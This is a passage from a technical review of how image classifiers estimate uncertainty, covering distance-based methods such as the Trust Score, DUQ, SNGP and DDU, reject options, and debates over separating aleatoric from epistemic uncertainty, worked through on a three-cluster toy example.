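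Lee and colleagues measure an input's distance to the nearest class centre, even if the network predicted a different class. This may make little difference in the last hidden layer, because they found that labelling images by the nearest centre was about as accurate as using the softmax. In earlier layers, an input's neighbours can belong to a different class from the one the network predicts.

"Near" also needs a careful definition. Liu and colleagues define distance from the training data as the average distance to all of it. By that measure, the sparse region between the three clusters, around (1.3, 1.3), is closer to the data than the centre of B is (about 2.8 compared with 3.7), even though the training examples are five times as dense at the centre of B. Practical methods, including Liu and colleagues' own, give most weight to nearby examples or measure the distance to a class centre.

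### Counting neighbours that disagree

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) check a prediction at every layer of the network. They record each layer's activations for all the training examples. For a new input, they find the k training examples with the most similar activations at each layer. The nonconformity of a candidate label is the number of these neighbours, across all layers, that have a different label.

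A label's nonconformity is the number of neighbours that disagree with it, and held-out examples show whether that number is unusually high. Suppose a network has four layers and k is 75, so an image of a digit has 300 neighbours. If 60 of them are not sevens, the nonconformity of "seven" is 60. If 45 of 750 held-out images have at least 60 neighbours that disagree with their true label, "seven" scores 45/750, or 6%. The method scores every class this way, predicts the class with the highest score, and uses that score as the prediction's credibility.

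Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. Its accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's. They then gave the networks unfamiliar images and compared average credibility with average softmax confidence.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters in computer fonts | 33% | 6% |
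| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 31% | 9% |
| House numbers | Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 52% | 15% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 33% | 18% |

Average credibility was lower than average softmax confidence in every case, but the two scores are on different scales. On ordinary house numbers, credibility was spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, while softmax confidence was mostly above 0.8. Credibility's low average on unfamiliar images therefore doesn't establish that it separates them from familiar images better than softmax confidence does. Comparing AUROCs would be fairer.

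The method can also give high credibility to an input far from all the training examples, because it counts the neighbours' labels and ignores their distance. With a thousand training examples per class, all 75 nearest neighbours of P4 would almost certainly belong to A if the method compared raw coordinates. P4 would then have a credibility of 100%, although it is 28 standard deviations from the centre of A. The unfamiliar images had low credibility because their neighbours had mixed labels, but the neighbours of other unfamiliar inputs may all share one label.

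Because the neighbours are real training examples, people can look at them. Papernot and McDaniel inspected images for which the method gave high credibility to a label that contradicted the dataset, and found digits that were mislabelled or ambiguous. They also examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a large image classifier labelled "basketball". Its nearest training images in that class showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air. After they cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours were tennis players on grass, which suggests that the ball had contributed to the first label.

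### Comparing the distances to two classes

The Trust Score of Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, uses distances instead of votes. For each training example, they measure how large a circle around it must be to contain k examples of its class, with k set to 10. They remove the share α of examples with the largest circles, since these lie in sparse regions and may be outliers. The score of a new input is then

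distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class,

where the distance to a class is the distance to its nearest remaining example. A score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one.

Jiang and colleagues also allow the score to use the distance to a class centre, which makes it easy to calculate for the four points. P1, for example, is √(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.22 from the centre of A and 3.80 from the centre of B, so its score is 3.80 / 0.22 ≈ 17.

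| Point | Distance to centre of A | Distance to nearest other centre | Trust Score | Share of class A farther out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.22 | 3.80 | 17 | 97.5% |
| P2 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 1.11 | 16% |
| P3 | 2.69 | 2.83 | 1.05 | 2.7% |
| P4 | 28.3 | 31.2 | 1.10 | practically 0% |

P4 has a large margin but a low Trust Score. The nearest other centre is 4 units from the centre of A, so an input at distance d from the centre of A is at most d + 4 from that other centre. Its score is therefore at most 1 + 4/d, a limit that falls towards 1 as the input moves away. But P4 scores almost the same as P2, a fairly ordinary member of A near a boundary. A user who sees only a score of 1.1 can't tell whether the input is far from A or near a boundary.

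Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the classes and with enough data, a high enough score means that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low enough score means that it disagrees. They point out that agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label. For example, the best possible classifier also labels P2 as A, and that label is wrong 40% of the time.

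In experiments on five small datasets with three kinds of classifier, the Trust Score was consistently better than the classifier's own confidence at identifying correct and incorrect predictions. Its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, it was little or no better than confidence, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. Using a different layer of the network made little difference.

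One reason, suggested by the four points, is that the centre-based score equals 1 exactly on the boundary between two classes, where the logit margin equals 0. If a network has already arranged its features in well-separated clusters, the ratio of distances may add little to the margin on familiar inputs. The score still has other uses. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) uses it in place of the rank the classifier gives the true class, which is unknown at test time. The aim is to build better sets of plausible labels rather than to accept or reject one label.

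### Measuring the distance to a class centre

Class-centre distance needs neither the individual neighbours nor a rival class. Lee and colleagues calculate the average features μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around their class averages. The score of an input with features h is

M = max over c of −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The quantity after the minus sign is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the spread in each direction. A step of length 3 counts as 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 3, but as 6 where it is 0.5. In the three-cluster example, the standard deviation is 1 in every direction, so the squared distances of P1 to P4 are 0.05, 3.6, 7.2 and 800. These distances rank the points by support and ignore how far they are from the boundary. Feinman and colleagues' kernel density detector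 also measures density in feature space, but without assuming Gaussian classes.

Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tried to detect photographs of house numbers. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.899, and distance to the nearest centre alone had 0.939. They then changed each image slightly to move its features towards the nearest centre, which helped separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and combined the distances from several layers. Together, these additions raised the AUROC to 0.991.

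Much of that gain depended on knowing the unfamiliar images in advance. Lee and colleagues had tuned the additions on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 house numbers. When they tuned on attacked versions of familiar images instead, the AUROC fell to 0.955. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.984 to 0.844, compared with 0.795 for softmax confidence. The method still outperformed softmax confidence, but by a much smaller margin. Kalita and Singh's tests showed that the plain distance does not always perform best.

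### When unfamiliar inputs get familiar features

A network may map unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, and no distance measure applied to those features can then separate them. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls this feature collapse.

Ordinary training does little to prevent collapse. In an example from van Amersfoort and colleagues, inputs have two numbers, both usually close to 0, and the label depends only on the sign of the first. An accurate network can ignore the second number completely and so treat the input (1, 1000) the same as (1, 0). This is a mistake if the second number is a medical measurement, where a value of 1000 should cause concern, but correct if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The labels alone therefore don't determine which differences a support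 measure should detect.

Their method, Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), trains the network to respond to changes in the input. It replaces the softmax with one score per class,

K_c = exp(−‖W_c h − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where e_c is the centre of class c, W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of coordinates in the centre and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and that score is also the measure of certainty. Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, but these scores can all be close to 0, as they would be at P4.

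During training, DUQ adds a penalty

λ (‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1)²,

where the gradient ∇ₓ measures how fast the sum of the class scores changes as the input changes. The penalty grows when the sum responds too strongly and also when it responds too weakly. The second part matters because a function that gives every input the same output is perfectly smooth and has collapsed completely.

The table gives the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers.

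| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax network | 0.906 |
| DUQ without the penalty | 0.861 |
| DUQ with the penalty | 0.927 |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 0.933 |

Without the penalty, measuring distance worked less well than using the softmax. With the penalty, it worked better, but accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. On an easier task, a network trained on pictures of clothing had to detect handwritten digits. DUQ scored 0.955, compared with 0.843 for a softmax network and 0.861 for the ensemble. The penalty made little difference on this task.

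Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative because the penalty does not affect input changes at right angles to the gradient, where collapse would still be possible. The method is also hard to scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) describes failed attempts to train DUQ with a larger network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The researchers blamed the penalty and got DUQ to work by switching to spectral normalization, the technique that Liu and colleagues use.

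Liu and colleagues' method, the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), limits how much each layer can distort distances. In a residual network, each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. Spectral normalization shrinks the block's weights whenever they could stretch distances by more than a chosen factor. If the correction changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs, with α below 1, the block's outputs are between 1 − α and 1 + α times as far apart as its inputs, so two different inputs can't get identical features.

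The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, the bounds are 0.5¹⁰ and 1.5¹⁰, so the network could shrink one distance a thousandfold and stretch another 58-fold. The proof also requires as many features as input numbers, whereas image networks usually compress thousands of numbers into hundreds. Liu and colleagues accept that preserving distances exactly is impossible in practice and probably undesirable, and they choose the limit by testing.

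SNGP also replaces the linear head with an approximate Gaussian process, which predicts from the similarity exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2) between the new input's features h and each training example's features h′. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and about 0.000004 at a distance of 5. Far from all the training examples, the logits approach 0 and the classes get equal probabilities, which is the prediction the worst-case argument supports. SNGP also calculates a variance v, which grows with distance from the training features, and divides the logits by √(1 + πv/8). With two classes and a logit margin of 4, the confidence is 0.98 if v is 0 and 0.86 if v is 10.

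However, the variance depends on more than support. In the two-class formula, each training example reduces it in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the example's predicted probability. An example with a predicted probability of 0.999 therefore reduces the variance about 1/250 as much as one with 0.5, so a dense region far from the boundary reduces it less than an equally dense region near the boundary.

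On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, both changes were necessary. The network remained confident far from the data when it had only spectral normalization. With the new output layer alone, it was highly confident about unfamiliar points whose features had collapsed onto those of familiar points. Liu and colleagues report that SNGP consistently outperformed other single-network methods on image and language tasks.

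Mukhoti and colleagues questioned whether the special output layers are needed. They kept the softmax, used residual connections and spectral normalization, and fitted a Gaussian density to the features after training. This simpler method detected unfamiliar inputs better than DUQ and SNGP, which suggests that well-behaved features matter more than the output layer. However, a review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), repeats a warning by Postels and colleagues that the reliability of these methods depends on the architecture and training choices.

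### Distances in high dimensions

Distances between points can become nearly equal when inputs have many coordinates. Suppose each coordinate of two random points is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation 1. With D coordinates, the squared distance between the points has mean 2D and standard deviation √(8D). For large D, the distance itself has a standard deviation of about 1/√(2D) of its mean, which is 3% with 512 coordinates and 1.3% with 3,072. The nearest and farthest examples are then almost equally far away, so the Trust Score is close to 1 everywhere.

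Neighbouring pixels in real images are related, and most combinations of pixel values look like noise. Jiang and colleagues prove that the error of their estimated high-density regions depends on the number of directions in which the data vary, not on the number of coordinates. But one term in their error bound shrinks as n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of those directions. Halving that term takes 16 times as many examples if d is 2, and about a trillion times as many if d is 20. The bound describes the worst case, so actual errors may shrink faster.

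Trained features reduce the problem further by forming clusters. But Jiang and colleagues reduced the features to 20 dimensions for their image experiments and still found little benefit. Loss of contrast may therefore explain only part of the result.

### Valid examples that are rare

A support threshold rejects some valid inputs by design. The point (−1.9, −1.9) has the same 2.7% support as P3, but it lies on the side of A away from both other classes. If there are only these three classes, its label is A with probability above 99.9999%. A rule that requires 5% support would still reject it.

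The refusals may also fall mostly on one group. If an unusual form of a disease makes up 1% of a class, a threshold that allows 5% of the class to be rejected could reject every such case. The Trust Score's filter can make this worse. With k set to 10, a tight group of eight valid examples looks sparse, because a circle around any of them must reach outside the group to contain ten. If α is large enough, the filter removes all eight, and a new case identical to one of them then appears far from its own class. Methods with one centre per class have a related problem, because the average of a class with two separate forms may lie in the empty space between them.

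Defenders of this view usually reply that low support means evidence is missing, not that the label is wrong. A person can review and label the case, which can then serve as new evidence. Class-centre methods make this easy because adding a class requires only a new average and an updated covariance. Lee and colleagues trained a network on half the classes of CIFAR-100 and added the rest in this way. Their method scored 40.0% on a combined measure of accuracy on old and new classes, compared with 32.7% for a softmax classifier with a retrained last layer.

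The reply holds if reviewers are available and a delay does little harm. Rare cases also often involve real errors, as the drusen in the retinal scans did. But a support score might not have caught those errors, because if the features of a rare case fall among those of a common class, the wrong label will appear well supported.

### Ambiguous inputs with plenty of support

P2 has reasonable support but is ambiguous. Real datasets also contain such cases. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that some cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 are indistinguishable at 32 by 32 pixels. Such an image can score as safe on class-centre distance because it lies close to familiar data.

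Methods that compare classes detect the ambiguity, but their scores combine it with missing support. Papernot and McDaniel's credibility score falls when the neighbours' labels disagree, whether the input is a blurred digit or a letter. DUQ has the same limitation, and van Amersfoort and colleagues say they have no formal way to separate its two kinds of uncertainty. The software library *probly* (2026) therefore provides only a total uncertainty for DUQ. Similarity-Distance-Magnitude activations also combine support and margin, but by design.

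A user who wants to reject both unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs therefore can't rely on support alone. Nearby training examples are at most a precondition for trusting the classifier's probabilities, and one class must still be clearly more probable than the others.

### Storing and searching the training data

Neighbour methods still need the training data after training. The early layers of Papernot and McDaniel's networks produce tens of thousands of activations per image. Storing one layer's activations for 60,000 images, with 20,000 activations per image and four bytes per activation, takes 4.8 gigabytes. Papernot and McDaniel speed up the search for neighbours with locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar examples so that the program compares a new input with only a few candidates.

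Class centres need much less space. For ten classes and 512 features, the centres and the covariance matrix take up about one megabyte. DUQ predicts about 25% more slowly than a softmax network, and its penalty makes each round of training take about five times as long. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) reports only a small overhead at prediction time for SNGP. However, a single centre cannot represent a small, separate group of valid examples that a neighbour search could still find.

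## The view that the two weaknesses should be reported separately

A single score, such as the Trust Score, can hide which weakness a prediction has. Some researchers therefore want separate scores for closeness to a boundary and support from training examples, because the two weaknesses have different causes and need different remedies.

### Why the cause matters

In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues compare two photographs. One clearly shows an object that the classifier has never seen but a person may well recognise. In the other, the object is completely hidden, so asking a person would not help and a new picture is needed.

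Ambiguity can also arise inside the classifier if its features omit a detail that separates two classes. Better features or a second opinion from a person or another model can then help. The margin alone doesn't show whether the detail is missing from the photograph or only from the features. At P2, no classifier that uses only x and y can improve on odds of 60 to 40, but a third measurement might separate A from B.

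The remedy for missing support is new labelled examples from a suitable source. In the case Young constructs, more data from the original source never helps, but a single observation obtained in another way removes the uncertainty.

Confusing the two problems can waste labels. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people should label next. Their pool held about 1,000 clear handwritten digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. They started with 20 labelled digits, added five at a time and retrained the network each time. When they chose the digits with the highest softmax entropy, accuracy peaked at about 50%. When they chose the digits with the lowest feature density, it reached 70% with 240 labelled digits. The mix was extreme, but selecting by density also worked better in a pool of ordinary digits, where it reached 90% accuracy with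 160 labels, compared with 245 for entropy.

### Rejection for ambiguity and for distance

Pattern recognition researchers separated the two problems long before deep networks became common. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea of a classifier that may decline to answer to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and declining costs c. Answering with the most probable class has an expected cost of 1 − max p_k(x), where p_k(x) is the probability of class k. Chow's rule is to decline if

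1 − max p_k(x) ≥ c.

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general rule for declining to answer: decline whenever the expected loss from answering is at least c, the loss assigned to declining. The probabilities need not be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2, the decision is the same whether the top probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

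Chow's rule assumes that the input belongs to one of the known classes. In 1993, Dubuisson and Masson dealt with incomplete knowledge of the classes by adding rejection by distance. Their classifier also declines if

f(x) = Σ π_k f_k(x) < t,

where f_k is the density of class k, π_k is the share of examples that belong to it, and t is a threshold. Despite its name, the rule uses a density, which becomes small far from every class.

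The table applies both rules to the three-cluster example, with c = 0.2 and t equal to 10% of the density at the centre of A.

| Point | Expected cost of answering | Density relative to centre of A | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.001 | 98% | Answer |
| P2 | 0.40 | 27% | Decline for ambiguity |
| P3 | 0.57 | 6% | Decline for both reasons |
| P4 | practically 0 | practically 0% | Decline for distance |

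A user can set c by judging how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. Users can't set t this way, because they can't tell from low density how likely the label is to be wrong. In practice, they can choose t by deciding how many ordinary inputs they are willing to reject.

*Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar pair of tests to neural networks, flagging an input if its softmax entropy is too high or its density is too low under every class. The paper's toy example has two crescent-shaped classes and three added clusters of unfamiliar points. Measuring distance from the training data detected only the farthest cluster, while measuring disagreement among the neighbours' labels detected only the cluster whose neighbours came from both classes.

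The choice of measures mattered. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar points, softmax confidence combined with distance to class centres detected 63% of the unfamiliar ones. Combining neighbour disagreement with a different measure of support, based on how well each class's main directions of variation could reconstruct the features, detected 96%. However, Kaur and colleagues use both tests to trigger the same warning, and in their main experiments they combine the results into a weighted score, so the user can't tell which test the input failed.

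*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks* (Soni, Shah and Moore, 2020) sorts predictions into certain, uncertain and outlier. An input is uncertain if its distances to the two most likely classes are nearly equal. The outlier check has to come first because outliers can also be nearly equidistant from two classes. P4, for example, is only about 10% farther from the second-nearest class than from the nearest. The method caught 86% of 10,000 images of random noise, but noise is an easy test. The printed formula also labels inputs at small distances as outliers, which contradicts the paper's text.

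### The confusion density matrix

Sun and colleagues add the classifier's mistakes on similar inputs as a third reason for doubt. Their method explains predictions that another uncertainty score has already flagged. It needs a validation set of labelled examples that the network did not train on.

The method first groups the validation examples by true class and predicted class. With three classes there are nine groups, such as "truly B, predicted A". For a new input x, it then computes the average similarity between the input's features and those of each group:

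P_ij(x) = average of κ(h(x), h(v)) over validation examples v of true class i and predicted class j.

Here h gives the features and κ is a similarity score that falls with distance. The nine values form the confusion density matrix. Unlike an ordinary confusion matrix, which counts a classifier's mistakes over a whole dataset, this one describes the neighbourhood of a single input. Suppose the classifier assigns an input to A and the matrix is as follows.

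| True class | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The boundary score adds up the similarities to correctly classified examples of the other classes, which are on the diagonal. Here it is 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31. The misclassification score adds up the similarities to examples that the classifier wrongly assigned to A, which are in the first column. Here it is 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42. An input can exceed the thresholds for both scores.

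The out-of-distribution score is 1 divided by an input's density, which is its average similarity to all the training examples. The score does not use the matrix. Sun and colleagues flag an input if its density is lower than that of every training example, so one isolated training example can set the threshold for the whole dataset. As the formula is written, a training example's density also includes its similarity to itself, which a new input's does not.

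The boundary score also differs from boundary distance because it detects only places where classes meet in the data, and the network can have boundaries elsewhere. The point (1.99, −10), for example, is almost exactly on the border between A and B, but it is ten standard deviations from the nearest examples of either class. Its boundary score would be close to 0, even though a step of just over 0.01 would flip its label.

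Sun and colleagues suggest a remedy for each category. Out-of-distribution inputs need labelled data from their part of the input space. For inputs near a boundary, adjusting the existing classifier may be enough. Inputs with only a high misclassification score may need different features or training data. In a toy example, a straight-line classifier put two small clusters on the wrong side. Shifting the line slightly could not fix these errors, and the method flagged the clusters for misclassification but not for closeness to the boundary.

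They also tried to improve predictions for inputs with high boundary and misclassification scores by training a new classifier only on the training examples most similar to those inputs. For linear classifiers, accuracy on these inputs rose as they discarded more of the dissimilar examples, until too few examples remained. This supports the idea that a second classifier can help with ambiguity, at least when the original one is too simple.

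### Testing the categories on clear, ambiguous and unfamiliar images

The main test used Dirty-MNIST, Mukhoti and colleagues' mixture of clear and ambiguous digits. Sun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on it and added 1,000 pictures of clothing to the 10,000 test digits. They treated clothing as out-of-distribution and ambiguous digits as boundary cases. For misclassification, they used a separate set in which half the predictions were wrong.

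Precision is the share of flagged examples that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category that the method flags. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. The table gives averages over eight runs.

| Category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Boundary | 0.959 | 0.963 | 0.961 |
| Misclassification | 0.918 | 0.932 | 0.924 |

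These scores are impressive, but the categories were built to be separable. Clothing looks nothing like digits, and the ambiguous digits were made by blending the features of two digits. Real unfamiliar inputs can resemble a known class, and real ambiguity may occur in regions with few training examples. The misclassification result also depends on the even split between right and wrong predictions. If only one prediction in twenty were wrong, the same detection rates would give a precision of about 37%.

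Sun and colleagues used the categories to examine existing uncertainty scores. A deep ensemble trains several networks separately and averages their predictions. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network but disables random units in each of many forward passes. Almost all of the 5% of test images with the highest ensemble uncertainty were out-of-distribution. Under dropout, some of the clothing images were among the most certain cases. The researchers suggest that extreme inputs can push the network's units so far that disabling some does not change the prediction.

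If both methods labelled cases only as "uncertain", a user would therefore get different kinds of cases to review from each. The comparison shows that the name of a score is a poor guide to what the score detects. It covers one dataset and does not show that ensembles always favour unfamiliar inputs.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Sun and colleagues explain flagged predictions afterwards, while Mukhoti and colleagues compute two readings for every input. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), takes both from one softmax network trained to limit feature collapse. After training, one pass through the training data gives the average features μ_c and the covariance matrix Σ_c of each class. The density of a new input's features h is then

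q(h) = Σ π_c N(h; μ_c, Σ_c),

where N is a Gaussian density and π_c is the share of training examples in class c. This is the support reading. The ambiguity reading is the softmax entropy,

H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

which is 0 if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes are equally likely.

The user checks the density first. If it is low, the input is unfamiliar and the user should ignore the entropy. If it is high, low entropy indicates a clear case and high entropy an ambiguous one. In the three-cluster example, entropy is 0.68 at P2 and practically 0 at P4. P4 would look like a clear case from its entropy alone, but its low density means that the input is unfamiliar.

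Networks trained on the same examples can extrapolate differently because training does not determine their softmax outputs far from the data. Suppose one network gives A a 99% probability at an unfamiliar point and another gives B 99%. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, but their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if an ensemble disagrees more about one input than another, but its average predictions have similar entropies for both, some possible member has lower entropy on the first input than on the second. A user with only one network cannot tell whether it is such a member.

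DDU uses two models because the best density model may not give the best class probabilities. In an example with three classes and 4% wrong labels, Mukhoti and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class. The resulting class probabilities showed no ambiguity at a point where the wrong labels had made the class uncertain. DDU therefore takes its class probabilities from the softmax, which learns them directly.

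The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images. The ensembles had five networks for the CIFAR tests and three for ImageNet, and the table shows the better of their two uncertainty scores.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax entropy | Feature density | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
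| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.831 | 0.830 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.555 |

Feature density was better than entropy in all four tests and about as good as the ensemble, though it used one network instead of several. But on ImageNet-O, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, even the best score was not far above chance. The result also depended on the architecture. For a network without residual connections, density scored 0.517 on ImageNet-O and the ensemble scored 0.566.

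### Whether the two uncertainties can be separated

Mukhoti and colleagues call their measures aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Critics object that estimates with these names rarely measure different things. The best-known method computes both from several predictions for the same input, often made by an ensemble. It takes the entropy of the average prediction as the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual predictions as the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part.

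For the two networks that disagreed, the total is 0.69, of which 0.06 is aleatoric and 0.63 epistemic. If both networks had given A and B even odds, the total would again be 0.69, but all of it would be aleatoric. The formula separates these cases, but de Jong and colleagues note that the two parts cannot both be at their maximum. With two classes, the total cannot exceed 0.69, so an input with maximum aleatoric uncertainty must have an epistemic uncertainty of 0, even if it is unfamiliar.

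*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this formula with twelve methods. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) adds that aleatoric estimates detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones do, and that epistemic estimates predict disagreement among human annotators about as well as aleatoric ones do.

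De Jong and colleagues reply that a correlation between the two estimates does not prove failure. If ambiguous images are also rare in the training data, the true uncertainties are correlated, and accurate estimates of them must be too. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between the true uncertainties on CIFAR-10 images that had each received about fifty human labels. They treated the distribution of labels as the true class probabilities and the network's excess loss over the best possible prediction as epistemic uncertainty. The correlation was 0.87, so much of the correlation between estimates on CIFAR-10 may come from the data. This defence is weaker for ImageNet, where Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45.

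A more direct test changes one kind of uncertainty while holding the other steady. De Jong and colleagues trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the available data, which should affect only epistemic uncertainty, but on CIFAR-10 the aleatoric estimates usually rose as the data grew. They also shuffled growing shares of the labels, which should affect mainly aleatoric uncertainty, and with the entropy formula the epistemic estimates stayed fairly steady. No method in the main experiments separated the two uncertainties completely. An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet later passed the test for epistemic estimates but not for aleatoric ones.

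Training from scratch may be important. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a comparison by de Jong and colleagues in which a pretrained network's epistemic estimates had a correlation of 0.985 with the amount of label noise, compared with 0.312 for a network trained from scratch. Many applications start from pretrained networks, so success with networks trained from scratch may not carry over to them.

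Uncertainty estimates can also be wrong because the model is too simple. If every network in an ensemble fits a straight line to a curved pattern, their predictions agree and the remaining error is counted as noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, argue that such bias inflates aleatoric estimates and lowers epistemic ones. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested 17 methods on partly artificial data for which they could calculate the true uncertainties. Most methods missed the error caused by bias. SNGP was one of the two methods that came closest to the true values, but the task was to predict numbers from tables, not to classify images.

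Better training may reduce the overlap. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each estimate its own parameters and training target. The epistemic part learns to predict avoidable errors, and the aleatoric part learns from ambiguity in the labels. The method substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks without harming predictions. It requires training data that records ambiguity, such as several human labels per input.

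Separate estimates are useful only if they improve decisions. Paplhám and colleagues found two image datasets on which the network's total expected loss and its avoidable part ranked the inputs differently, so a pair of estimates could have helped. They compared each method's best single estimate with the best weighted combination of its two estimates. For each, they measured the shortfall from the ideal trade-off between the two kinds of loss. The combination reduced this shortfall by only 4% on one dataset and 9% on the other. On most of their other datasets, one perfect score would have been nearly enough, so those datasets could not show whether two estimates help.

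### Measuring margin and support directly

These objections apply to attempts to divide a prediction's uncertainty into two parts, but the case for reporting two measurements does not depend on that division. A user can measure a logit margin and a feature density without deciding which uncertainty is aleatoric, a term that, according to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), has several conflicting meanings.

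Measures of the two weaknesses also overlap less than the usual uncertainty estimates do. Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between class-centre distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax network on ImageNet. Class-centre distance was unrelated to disagreement among human annotators, while uncertainty from the softmax network and nearly all the other methods correlated with that disagreement at 0.37 to 0.46. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend combining separate measures instead of splitting the uncertainty of one prediction.

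But two measures can have a low correlation without either being accurate. In the same benchmark, class-centre distance was the best method for detecting corrupted photographs, partly because the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity. Its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. DDU, which also measures density in feature space, was the worst, with an AUROC of 0.675. A method that detects unfamiliar inputs well may not help with other decisions either. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by how well they detected unfamiliar images and by how well they identified avoidable loss on CIFAR-10. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were similar to those in CIFAR-10, and 0.04 when they were very different.

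Direct measurement also loses some of the explanation that made separate readings of margin and density attractive. A small margin may reflect real overlap between classes, poor features or too little training. Low density may mean that the input is new or just a rare member of a known class. The two readings narrow down the possible causes, but someone still has to examine the case before choosing a remedy.

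Automatic systems may have nobody to do that. The software library *probly* reports DDU's density and entropy separately and doesn't combine them into one score. If a user has it choose which predictions to withhold, it uses only the entropy by default. At P4, where entropy is practically zero, it would not withhold the prediction, despite the density reading.

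## Does confidence fall as inputs leave the training data?

Confidence does not fall at P4, although P4 is far from the training data. A large margin therefore does not guarantee training support, and a separate density reading is still needed. Researchers disagree about how typical P4 is of trained networks. A theorem suggests that such points lie in almost every direction, but measurements on real images are less alarming.

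### Why confidence rises along a ray

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input to a ReLU network drives the network's confidence towards 1.

The proof starts from the fact that the network only multiplies and adds as long as no ReLU unit switches between passing its value on and outputting zero. The switching points therefore divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and in each region the logits are

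f(x) = Vx + a,

where the matrix V has one row per class and a is a list of constants. Both V and a change from region to region. Convolutions, skip connections and max pooling all fit this description.

Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a straight ray from the origin. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it, so the ray cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the logits of classes i and j is

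α (v_i − v_j) · x + (a_i − a_j),

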